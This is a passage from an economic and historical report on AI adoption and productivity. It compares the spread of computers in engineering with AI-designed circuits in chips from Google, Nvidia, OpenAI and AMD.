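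Other figures come from less representative groups. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026.

By the end of 2025, about the same share of workers used AI as had used computers around 1990. AI reached that share three years after the launch of ChatGPT, while computers took about nine years from the launch of the IBM PC. But most of this AI use is light. Only 12% of workers in Allen's data used generative AI every day, whereas a bookkeeper who had a computer in 1990 probably used it for much of the day. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude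 that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres creates work for builders and suppliers, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. Building a data centre raises GDP even if the centre is never used, so growth from construction can't be used to judge whether AI makes work more productive.

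The construction is enormous. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that it will average about 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms. Its effect on GDP so far is small. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards GDP, leaving

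1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%.

The simulation also allows for knock-on effects and higher interest rates, and again gives about 0.3%. Share prices rose with the boom, making people wealthier and more willing to spend. Including that spending brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman sees some signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

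In a July interview with the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Furman estimated that AI had raised productivity by a total of roughly half a percentage point since 2019. He also divided companies into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. Most have barely started. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. For example, if companies that make up 10% of the economy became 8% more productive and another 10% became 3% less productive, national productivity would be 0.5% higher.

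The first group is in the dip of the J-curve, but the second group is larger and suggests a simpler reason for the small total. Companies that barely use AI can't gain much from it, just as companies with few computers couldn't gain much from them in the 1980s.

Surveys of executives fit this account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected output per employee over the previous three years. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and American executives reported productivity gains in a later survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026). The measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived.

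American productivity growth has risen in recent years, and economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. In February, Ma (2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*) reported that a Stanford expert believes the economy is entering the rising part of the J-curve. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates generative AI. The think tank EIG makes a similar point about timing, but adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that AI didn't cause the gains of 2024 and 2025 and that growth slowed in 2026. The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the original pickup, and a contribution as small as the one Furman estimates would be hard to detect in a few years of national data.

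Economists disagree even more about the size of future gains. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. The multiplication is sound, but the 4.6% came from studies of much weaker models and now looks too low. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu's view with that of Brynjolfsson, who thinks the gains could be massive.

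The American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.7% a year. That is roughly half the acceleration after 1995. Furman's central forecast, also from the July interview, is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would still be slower than during the computer boom.

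## What happened when computers took over parts of engineering?

Engineers were among the first people to use computers, but they handed over their work one task at a time, for about half a century. This is probably the closest parallel to AI's arrival in physics and circuit design. In both cases, machines began to do work that skilled people had done, and somebody had to decide when the output was good enough to build from.

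The table below dates three stages in each of eight cases. The first demonstration is the first working example. Production use begins when an organisation first uses the new method for real work, and ordinary practice begins when most organisations in the field use it routinely. The date for ordinary practice is a judgement and could easily be five years out. Figures in brackets are years since the first demonstration.

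| Case | First demonstration | First production use | Ordinary practice | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | 1950 | 1954 (4) | Mid-1960s (about 15) | Weak computers and faulty models |
| Finite elements | 1943 | Mid-1950s (about 12) | About 1970 (about 27) | Waiting for computers |
| Fluid dynamics at Boeing | 1970 | About 1980 (about 10) | Mid-1990s (about 25) | Computing cost, slow set-up and checking |
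| SPICE circuit simulator | 1971 | Mid-1970s (about 4) | About 1980 (about 9) | Small computers and rough transistor models |
| Mead–Conway design method | 1978 | About 1983 (about 5) | Mid-1980s (about 7) | Training designers and getting chips made |
| Logic synthesis | About 1980 | Mid-1980s (about 5) | Mid-1990s (about 15) | Matching the quality of hand-made designs |
| Numerical control | 1952 | 1957 (5) | About 1990 (about 38) | Price, programming and long-lived machines |
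| Industrial robots | 1959 | 1961 (2) | Mid-1980s, for welding cars (about 26) | Rearranging the work around the robot |

### Simulating weather, structures and airflow

Around the time of the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a six-hour weather forecast by hand. According to *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather agency NOAA, such a forecast took at least six weeks for two points on the map, and Richardson's was so wrong that nobody tried again until 1948.

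In 1950 a group that included Jule Charney and John von Neumann used the ENIAC computer to make four 24-hour forecasts. The group covered North America with 270 points about 700 km apart and calculated the air's movement in three-hour steps, according to History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer*. Each forecast took about a day to compute, roughly as long as the period it covered.

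A finer grid would have shown more detail, but at a steep cost. The calculation becomes unstable if the air can cross much more than one grid square in a single step. The ENIAC grid could therefore handle winds of up to about

700 km / 3 hours ≈ 233 km/h.

Halving the distance between points takes eight times as much arithmetic, because there are four times as many points and, to keep the same limit on wind speed, twice as many steps.

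According to History of Information, Sweden's air force began issuing routine computer weather forecasts three times a week in December 1954. The American service followed in May 1955 with forecasts that NOAA's *Our History* describes as unusable. *The decade the forecast got good* (michalbrennek, 2026) reports that the service's computer memory failed about every 30 minutes and that its model broke down near the equator, which spoiled the results elsewhere. The service produced useful forecasts only in 1958, with a faster computer and a simpler model that treated the atmosphere as one layer instead of three. If production use means useful forecasts, the American lag was eight years.

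Forecasters could quickly find out that the first model was bad and that its replacement was better, because they could check forecasts against the actual weather every day. AI weather models have had the same advantage.

Structural engineers had a harder time checking their programs. The finite element method calculates how an object bends and where it is under most stress. An engineer divides the object into small pieces, such as triangles, and assumes that each one stretches in a simple way. The stiffness of a piece links the forces on its corners to the distances they move. Putting all the pieces together gives

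Ku = f,

where u lists the movements of the corners, f lists the loads on them and K holds the stiffnesses. A computer solves these equations for u and works out the stresses from it.

The mathematician Richard Courant used triangles in this way in a 1941 lecture, published in 1943, on the twisting of a solid column. Boeing's engineers developed their version in the early 1950s to analyse aircraft wings. Ray Clough, a Berkeley professor who spent the summer of 1952 at the company, traced the idea to other engineers' models of structures as assemblies of bars. Boeing might have arrived at the method without Courant's paper, so the 12 years in the table don't measure how long the paper took to reach a factory.

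Clough coined the name "finite element method" in 1960, in a conference paper that did not impress most of the audience. Liu, Li and Park (2021), in *Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method*, explain that the only digital computer in Berkeley's engineering college when the work began could solve at most 40 equations, so Clough had to use large pieces and his stress results were rough. Two years later, with better computers, Clough and his colleague Edward Wilson used about 200 triangles to analyse the Norfork Dam in Arkansas, which had cracked during construction in 1942. A mesh of that size has roughly 120 corners, each of which can move in two directions, so it needs about 240 equations. The table K then has 57,600 entries, compared with 1,600 for 40 equations, though most are zero because each corner connects only to its neighbours.

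The dam analysis gave the right position and size for the crack. This helped persuade engineers, although it was easier than a true prediction because everyone already knew where the crack was. Clough also gave the program away. He thought the method had gained universal acceptance in structural mechanics by 1965, according to Illinois Institute of Technology's *Finite Element Method*. NASA asked for bids that year to write a general program, NASTRAN, and aerospace companies were using it by the early 1970s. The Boeing 747, introduced in 1969, was the first large airliner that engineers analysed extensively with the method, according to *Finite Element Analysis*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

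Engineers had relied on the method for a decade before mathematicians began to prove, in the late 1960s, that it converges on the right answer as the pieces shrink. Engineers also took shortcuts that broke the proofs' assumptions. They checked these with a "patch test", in which they simulated a load that should stretch a small group of pieces evenly and checked whether the program calculated an even stretch.

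Car makers adopted simulation later because simulating a crash takes far more computing. A crash program advances in time steps, each shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest piece of the simulated car. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres a second, so a 5-millimetre piece allows steps of about a millionth of a second, and a crash lasting a tenth of a second needs 100,000 of them. Liu and colleagues report that by the end of the 1980s the three big American car makers had thousands of workstations running such programs.

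Computational fluid dynamics applies the same general approach to airflow. In 1970 Earll Murman and Julian Cole, then at Boeing, calculated the flow over a wing section close to the speed of sound, including the shock wave. Boeing ran perhaps 100 to 200 flow simulations in 1973 and more than 20,000 in 2002.

Airflow is difficult to simulate because it contains swirls of many sizes. The number of grid points needed to capture all of them grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the momentum of the air with its stickiness. For an airliner's wing Re is about 50 million, which gives

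(5 × 10⁷)^(9/4) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ points.

No computer can handle all the small swirls in the airflow, so engineers approximate their average effect with formulas. These formulas can fail near the limits of flight. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes simulations that gave three different solutions for the same flight condition. Engineers then have to find out which one is right, usually in a wind tunnel.

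Early simulations could also be too slow to affect a design. Raj (2020), an aerodynamicist who worked at Lockheed, recalls being asked in 1991 how many extra rounds of design the most advanced simulations had made possible on the YF-22 fighter, and the answer was zero.

### Designing circuits

Circuit designers once tested an idea by wiring up separate components on a board. This worked poorly for integrated circuits because a transistor on a chip behaves differently from one on a board. Making a trial chip instead took weeks. IBM and Boeing had written circuit simulators by the mid-1960s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SPICE developed*. Berkeley's SPICE, which began as a class project, became the standard simulator.

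SPICE finds the voltages at which the current flowing into each junction of a circuit equals the current flowing out. A transistor's current isn't proportional to its voltage, so the equations are hard to solve directly. The program starts from a guess, replaces each transistor with a straight-line approximation near that guess, solves the simpler equations, and repeats with the new voltages until they stop changing. When voltages change over time, it does this at each time step.

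SPICE's main author, Laurence Nagel, distributed some copies in 1971, and Berkeley announced the program in 1973. At first it could handle only about 25 transistors. Even so, almost every electrical engineering school was using it within a few years (Nagel, 2004, *The Life of SPICE*). Nagel does not know why it did so well, but suspects that being free helped. Students learned the program at university, took jobs in the chip industry and wrote to Berkeley for a copy.

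Designers learned how far to trust the circuit simulator SPICE by comparing its results with measurements of real chips. The equations for currents and junctions are reliable, so most errors came from the descriptions of individual transistors. Chip factories now measure their own transistors and give customers the numbers to enter into the simulator. After drawing the chip, designers run the simulation again to include the wiring's unwanted resistance and capacitance, a step that IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, describes as routine.

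By the late 1970s, chips had become too complicated for designers to draw every part with a particular factory's process in mind. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox replaced each factory's long list of rules with a short set expressed in one unit of length, λ. A wire of one material had to be at least 2λ wide, for example, and another at least 3λ. When a factory could print finer lines, it reduced λ and the same drawing still worked. Cutting λ from 2.5 to 2 micrometres shrinks a chip's area to

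(2 / 2.5)² = 0.64,

or 64% of what it was.

The rules were simple enough for a program to check and for a student to learn in a term. Conway taught the method at MIT in 1978. In 1979 Xerox collected about 80 designs from a dozen universities, had a factory make them together on shared wafers, and returned the chips in about a month, so first-time designers could test their own chips. One of these designs was an early version of the graphics processor on which Jim Clark founded Silicon Graphics. Experienced designers complained that the simple rules wasted space, and large chip companies kept their own rules for products where chip area was critical. But the industry did adopt the separation between the people who design a chip and the factory that makes it.

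Logic synthesis software automated the next part of the work, turning a designer's register-transfer-level code into a network of logic gates. This code describes a circuit in a form similar to a computer program, and AI models now write it too. The software looks for smaller or faster networks that do the same thing. For example, "a and b, or a and c" needs three gates, but the equivalent "a and (b or c)" needs two. A real chip involves an enormous number of such choices, and early programs often made worse ones than a skilled engineer would.

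IBM was experimenting with synthesis around 1980 and used it for mainframe chips by the middle of the decade. Synopsys began selling a synthesis program in the late 1980s, and within about ten years synthesis was normal for digital chips. Designers could check that the new network was correct without a laboratory test by simulating the code and the gates with the same inputs, and by the 1990s programs could prove the two equivalent. Designers still had to check speed, which depends on the length of the wires, and synthesis programs could only roughly estimate that length before anyone had laid out the chip.

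### Automating machine tools and assembly

In 1952, engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine controlled by coded instructions instead of by a machinist. The US Air Force had paid for it because helicopter rotors needed more precision than a skilled machinist could easily achieve. Its controller had 250 vacuum tubes and 175 relays, according to Today's Machining World (2011). Commercial "numerically controlled" machines appeared in 1955, and a few factories had installed them by 1957.

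At first, numerically controlled machine tools hardly spread beyond aircraft makers, who did much of their business under government contracts that reimbursed their costs. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, explain that Japanese companies designed cheaper machines in the late 1960s by leaving out the sensors that checked the position of the cutting edge. These machines weren't precise enough for aircraft but suited many other industries. In the mid-1970s, microprocessors replaced much of the special electronics, which made precise machines cheaper too.

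Even so, only 4.7% of the machine tools in American metalworking factories were numerically controlled in 1983, 31 years after the demonstration. *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987) reports that the share was 17.3% among tools less than five years old and 0.8% among those at least 20 years old. Factories keep machine tools for decades, so the overall share changes slowly even when buyers' preferences have changed.

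The share also depends heavily on what is counted. In the mid-1980s numerically controlled machines made up about 6% of new American machine tools by number and 45% by value. The gap is what we would expect from their price, which for metal-cutting machines was about 13 times that of a conventional tool:

(0.06 × 13) / (0.06 × 13 + 0.94) ≈ 0.45.

One of these machines could often do the work of several older ones, so counting machines understates how much production had changed. Boustan and colleagues estimate that by 1990 computerised tools made up 40% of the value of all tools in aircraft manufacturing and 25% in car making. Nobody recorded adoption by industry directly, so they inferred these figures from the tools each industry owned in 1958 and from later exports by Germany, Japan and Italy.

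Factories began using industrial robots sooner after their invention. A prototype existed in 1959, and in 1961 General Motors used a robot called Unimate in New Jersey to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. But by 1980 American factories had only a few thousand robots. The early ones repeated a fixed set of movements and couldn't see, so every part had to arrive in exactly the same place. They suited welding car bodies, where thousands of identical parts come down a line. A factory making small batches of different products would have had to pay for new fixtures and programming each time, which could cost more than the robot.

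Robots began to spread more widely in the 1990s. Factories had a record 5 million in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) reports that in 2024 there were 204 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in North America and 267 in Western Europe. Boustan and colleagues note that four industries account for around 70% of robot adoption.

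### Which causes of delay recur?

The cost of computing was the most common cause of delay. It limited the first weather forecasts, finite element models, airflow simulations and versions of SPICE, the circuit simulator. Expensive electronics also held back numerical control of machine tools. But faster computers weren't always enough. The American weather service also needed a better forecasting model, and a robot in 1970 would still have been unable to see even if computing had been free.

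Validation mattered in every case, but some results were much easier to check than others. A machinist can measure a finished part in minutes, and a forecaster can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, but testing a wing requires a model and a wind tunnel. Logic synthesis is the most favourable case because a computer can check most of the result. It still took about 15 years to become ordinary practice, so easy checking doesn't guarantee fast adoption. Designers knew the early circuits were correct but objected that they were too big or too slow.

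Certification explains much less of the delay than one might expect. No regulator had to approve a weather model, a circuit simulator or a machine tool's controller before people could use it. Certification did matter for aircraft, because regulators must approve the finished design. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball 2008), a presentation by a Boeing chief engineer, describes certification as still relying on demonstration, and certification by simulation as a hope for the future. But engineers could use simulation to choose an aircraft design long before regulators would accept it as proof.

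All eight changes required people to learn new skills, but retraining seems to have caused long delays only where many experienced workers needed it. Universities taught new engineers to use SPICE and the Mead–Conway rules. According to *Applied mathematics has met the machine before* (Dutykh, 2026), the human "computers" who had done calculations by hand moved into programming. At NASA's Langley laboratory, Dorothy Vaughan taught her group FORTRAN, a programming language, before its machine arrived. Machine shops had more trouble because early numerical control needed so much programming that, by one estimate, it moved work from machinists to programmers without saving much labour. Later, according to a revised version of Boustan and colleagues' *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, the industries more exposed to these tools became more productive but cut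 production jobs, and some workers returned to education.

Links to existing tools helped the circuit programs most. Synthesis programs read languages that designers already used for simulation, and they chose from gates that factories could already make. SPICE's file format became so common that nearly every later circuit program could read it. Old tools can also slow the adoption of new ones. In the 1970s aerospace companies still maintained their own finite element programs and custom versions of NASTRAN, according to Bartholomew (2016), and Ball lists past investment in software among the obstacles to using new hardware.

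### Did design software spread faster than factory machinery?

Design software spread faster than numerical control and robots, but it was no quicker to reach its first production use. The six design methods took a median of about five years to go from demonstration to production use, while numerical control took five and robots took two. The median time to ordinary practice was about 15 years for the design methods, compared with about 38 for numerical control and 26 for robots in car welding alone.

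One obvious reason is the cost of copying. Berkeley could send SPICE to a company for the price of a tape, and the company could run it on a computer it already had. A machine shop had to buy each new tool while its old ones still worked, which is also why factory owners had delayed replacing their line shafts with electric motors.

But part of the gap between finite elements and numerical control comes from how people count adoption. An aircraft company that ran NASTRAN counts as a user even if most of its engineers never touched the program, while a factory with one computerised lathe and 50 manual ones counts as only 2% converted. Another part comes from the customers, who were a few dozen large aerospace companies for finite elements and thousands of small machine shops for numerical control. Within the aircraft industry, both were in use by about the same time, in the late 1950s. A design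 tool that thousands of small firms had to buy might also have spread slowly.

### Did simulation replace physical tests?

The best-known figures come from Boeing. Its engineers built and tested about 77 wings for the 767, which they designed around 1980, and only seven for recent models such as the 787 and the 747-8, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). That is a fall of 91%. The amount of wind-tunnel testing fell by only about 50%, so the company must have tested each remaining wing far more, if both figures cover the same work:

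0.50 / (7/77) = 5.5 times as much.

Boeing's counts of wing configurations vary, but all show a large drop. In a press release, Boeing (2003) gave more than 50 for the 767 and expected no more than a dozen for the 787, while Ball's slides show a fall from 77 to 11. Simulation probably wasn't the only cause, because Boeing's engineers could also draw on their experience with several earlier aircraft. The figures come from the company's supercomputer users, who had reason to stress the benefits.

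Engineers mostly gave up the tests that helped them choose between designs and kept the tests that confirmed the final design. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load the plane was expected to meet in service. Regulators require 150%. American rules let a manufacturer rely on analysis alone only if the method has already proved reliable on similar structures, so a modified aircraft may not need a test that a new one does. Car makers simulate thousands of crashes, but safety agencies still crash real cars.

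Chip design came closest to eliminating a kind of test. Designers stopped building trial versions of digital chips from separate components, because a large chip would need millions of components. They still test the first chips from the factory, and sometimes find faults that force them to pay for another version.

Engineers also used some of the savings to do analyses they couldn't do before. Boeing says its engineers could analyse six or seven load combinations for the 707 in the 1950s, and that by 2009 they were simulating thousands.

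## How quickly are AI-designed circuits reaching working chips?

Circuits that AI designed or improved are working in processors from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but the best-known chips that AI designed almost entirely have run only in pre-silicon tests or on reprogrammable hardware. The lag between an AI advance and a working chip is likely to be short, because computers can check most of the design work and the factories that make chips already exist. AI models now also rewrite register-transfer-level code (RTL), which logic synthesis software turns into gates.

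### From specification to sale

| Step | What happens | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects decide what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power | Little, since people still write most specifications |
| RTL | Engineers describe the circuit in code | Writes the code or proposes improvements |
| Verification | Engineers check that the code does what the specification requires | Writes tests and helps to trace faults |
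| Physical layout | Software converts the RTL into gates, positions them and connects them | Draws gates, positions large parts and tunes the software's settings |
| Tape-out | The company sends the finished layout for manufacture | Nothing, as this is a date and not a task |
| Fabrication | A factory builds the chip in layers and packages it | Little that affects a particular design |
| First silicon | Engineers test the first samples and look for faults | Helps to write and tune the chip's software |
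| Qualification | Engineers stress samples to see how long they last | Little |
| Volume sale | The factory makes the chip in quantity for customers | Helps to adapt software to the chip |

A high-performance chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out, according to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026). The processor maker AMD gives the same range for the design cycles of earlier AI chips but says that companies have since cut them to 12 months. The 12-month figure may describe the interval between one chip and the next, since a company that runs two projects at once can release a chip every year even if each one takes two years.

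Verification takes a little more than half of the average project's time, according to Wilson Research Group's surveys for Siemens. Engineers simulate the RTL with many test inputs and start testing software long before they have a chip. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip design software, describes how AMD did this for its MI455X processor with emulators, machines that imitate an unfinished chip.

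One of the largest savings in layout comes from Nvidia. Most of a digital chip is built from standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates that engineers must redraw for each new manufacturing process. Nvidia has 2,500 to 3,000 of them. Tom's Hardware reports that redrawing them used to take eight engineers about 10 months, and that a reinforcement learning system now does it overnight on a single processor. That saves about 80 months of engineers' work, but it shortens a chip project by 10 months only if everyone else was waiting for the cells.

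After tape-out, the schedule depends mainly on the factory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that making a wafer of chips takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks. A fault that software can't work around requires another version of the chip and several more months in the factory. Extra versions are common. In Wilson's 2024 survey, only 14% of projects got a usable chip at the first attempt.

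Qualification also takes a minimum amount of time. Engineers run samples hot, because heat speeds up many of the processes that wear a chip out. A widely used industry test keeps 231 chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and allows no failures. The usual formula for how much faster a chip ages in the test is

exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the normal operating temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to set off the failure. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times faster at 125°C, so the six weeks represent about nine years of use.

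### AlphaChip and the dispute over its evidence

In April 2020, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google posted a paper on using reinforcement learning to arrange the parts of a chip. Nature published a version in June 2021, and Google later named the method AlphaChip.

AlphaChip decides where the large components of a block should go, most of which are memories. It places them one at a time on a grid. A conventional program then positions the small gates around them, and AlphaChip receives the score

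R = −(wire length) − λ(congestion) − γ(density).

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ are weights. The system can't try every layout, because 1,000 components can be arranged on 1,000 grid squares in 1,000! (more than 10^2,500) ways. According to the Nature paper, the method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of engineers, who could need months.

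Other researchers doubted the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as closely as it could from Google's partly published code. Simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better than the rebuilt method, and so did a commercial program. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked at Synopsys, argued that Google had used weak comparisons and objected that AlphaChip's runs had started with position information from a commercial program.

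Google replied that the San Diego group had skipped a central part of the method, training the system on other blocks first, and had used far less computing power and older kinds of chip. Nature attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and removed the warning a year later, when the paper's authors published an addendum.

The dispute is hard to settle because Google's best results come from confidential designs. Google says that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of its TPU v5e, an AI processor, and 25 blocks of a later one called Trillium, with wires about 3% and 6% shorter, respectively, than in the engineers' layouts. Another program might have done as well, but the layouts were good enough to manufacture, which is all that matters for estimating a lag. Google offered the TPU v5e to cloud customers in August 2023, three years and four months after the first paper.

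### Optimisers and arithmetic circuits

Synopsys began selling an AI optimiser for chip design, DSO.ai, in March 2020. Layout software has many settings, which engineers used to adjust by experience. DSO.ai runs the software many times with different settings and learns which combinations improve a chip's power use, performance and area. By February 2023, according to Synopsys, customers had used DSO.ai in 100 commercial tape-outs (finished designs sent for manufacture). It spread quickly partly because it adjusts programs that chip companies already had. Synopsys's rival Cadence introduced a similar product, Cerebrus, in 2021.

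The memory maker SK hynix reported that in one project DSO.ai reduced gate area by 15% and total chip area by 5%. Gates are only part of a chip, which also needs room for memory and external connections. Most percentages that companies publish for AI-designed circuits refer to gates or single blocks, so the gain for the whole chip is usually smaller.

Nvidia has gone further and let AI design circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists arithmetic circuits among five stages of chip design where the company applies AI. When a circuit adds two binary numbers, each digit of the sum may depend on a carry from all the digits before it, and the gates that work out the carries can be arranged in many ways. In a 2021 paper, Nvidia's researchers described PrefixRL, which learned to arrange these gates by trial and error. One of its adders was 25% smaller than an equally fast adder from a leading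 commercial program. Nvidia's H100 processor, which went on sale in 2022, contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. The H100's design was finished too early for Nvidia to have started using the method after publishing the paper.

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, made a much smaller change to a TPU. It generates many versions of a program and keeps modifying the ones that score best. DeepMind gave it the RTL code for a matrix multiplication circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and it found bits that the circuit didn't need. Engineers verified the new version, and in May 2025 Google said it would go into an upcoming TPU. DeepMind's paper adds that synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, had independently found the same saving, so the change was useful as a demonstration but probably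 made little difference to the finished chip.

### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, runs trained AI models for users and isn't meant for training new ones. OpenAI did the core design with some help from the chip company Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) reports that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest such cycle for an advanced, high-performance chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* because they start from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The two figures are compatible, since the first seven months presumably went on recruiting and deciding what the chip should do. Together, the figures imply that detailed design began in early 2025 and tape-out came in autumn 2025.

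OpenAI developed its chip in nine months, half the usual time according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). That holds if the usual time is 18 to 24 months, but nine months is only a quarter less than the 12-month cycle that AMD describes. AI wasn't the only reason for the speed, which OpenAI partly credits to Broadcom's experience and to close work between its own hardware and software teams.

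For comparison, Google's designers took 15 months to get the company's first TPU from the start of the project to use in data centres in 2015, without help from AI models. By the same measure, Jalapeño will take nearly two years if OpenAI keeps to its plan, but the TPU was a much simpler chip, made with an older process.

More than half of that time comes after tape-out. In June 2026, samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing its software, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of the year, about 14 months after tape-out. OpenAI doesn't currently sell Jalapeño to anyone else, as Roach reports in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC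 is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026), so the market lag will end when the chip enters routine service.

AI has also sped up the software work. Engineers at OpenAI used its Codex programming tool to get three models that weren't in the original plan running well on the chip within two months. For some parts of one of these models, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code.

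### How AI made the arithmetic units smaller

OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, as 郑 explains in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (2026). Synthesis software can already simplify logic, but it has limited freedom to move registers, which hold data from one clock tick to the next. A model that edits the RTL, the code that describes the circuit, can move the registers and reorganise the calculation around them.

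郑 gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the results. A simple design adds the 16 products one after another, so each addition waits for the one before. A better design adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs of sums, and so on. It still needs 15 additions, but they take only

log₂ 16 = 4 rounds.

The designer must also choose where to put the registers. Storing all 16 of the 16-bit products takes 16 × 16 = 256 bits. Putting the registers after two rounds of addition takes 4 × 18 = 72 bits, because only four 18-bit sums remain. But the chip must then do the multiplication and both rounds of addition within one clock cycle. If they don't fit, the whole chip may have to run more slowly.

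The largest reported improvement was to a multiplier. Its gates took up about 15% less area, and it finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced gate area by about 13% in the vector units, which work on lists of numbers, and by about 10% in the matrix units, which multiply tables of numbers.

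The finished chips show that these circuits work, but they can't confirm the 13% and 10% figures, because OpenAI didn't make a second Jalapeño without the changes for comparison. Those figures also exclude the rest of the chip.

OpenAI measured the whole chip's performance on three publicly available AI models. The chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems used for comparison, and it responded faster. Shan and colleagues tested the chip at OpenAI's laboratory and found that, on several open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

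The "per watt" matters, because OpenAI divided each chip's output by its maximum rated power. Jalapeño has a rating of 700 watts and Nvidia's chips have ratings of 1,200 or 1,400 watts. On the largest of the three models, Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño processed 18,195 tokens (fragments of words) a second per kilowatt, and Nvidia's GB300 processed 11,862. Multiplying by the ratings gives the output of a single chip:

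18,195 × 0.7 ≈ 12,700 for Jalapeño, and 11,862 × 1.4 ≈ 16,600 for the GB300.

Nvidia's chip therefore did about 30% more work but had twice the power rating. Power often limits a data centre, so OpenAI's measure is reasonable. Neither measure shows how much the AI-improved arithmetic contributed, since Jalapeño also has a new architecture, and OpenAI designed its memory, network and software to work together.

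### What AMD got from OpenAI's models

The AMD result is more surprising because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving the circuits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had rewritten the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved their PPA by up to 14%. OpenAI describes this as about a year's progress in under five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual rate. The models also improved blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU by less than 10%.

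*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the processor as upcoming. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and others in the design files for later versions. Neither company has published measurements from finished chips.

It isn't clear what the 14% consists of, because OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for power, performance and area. Suppose the score is performance divided by the product of power and area. A block could then improve by 14% by running 14% faster with no other change, or by improving each of the three quantities by about 4.5%, since

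1.045³ ≈ 1.14.

The first would matter most to someone who wants a faster block, and the second might hardly be noticeable in a finished processor. Even a block that runs 14% faster won't speed up the processor if something else limits the processor's speed. "A year's progress" refers to the usual rate of improvement in these blocks, so it doesn't mean that AMD will release the processor seven months early.

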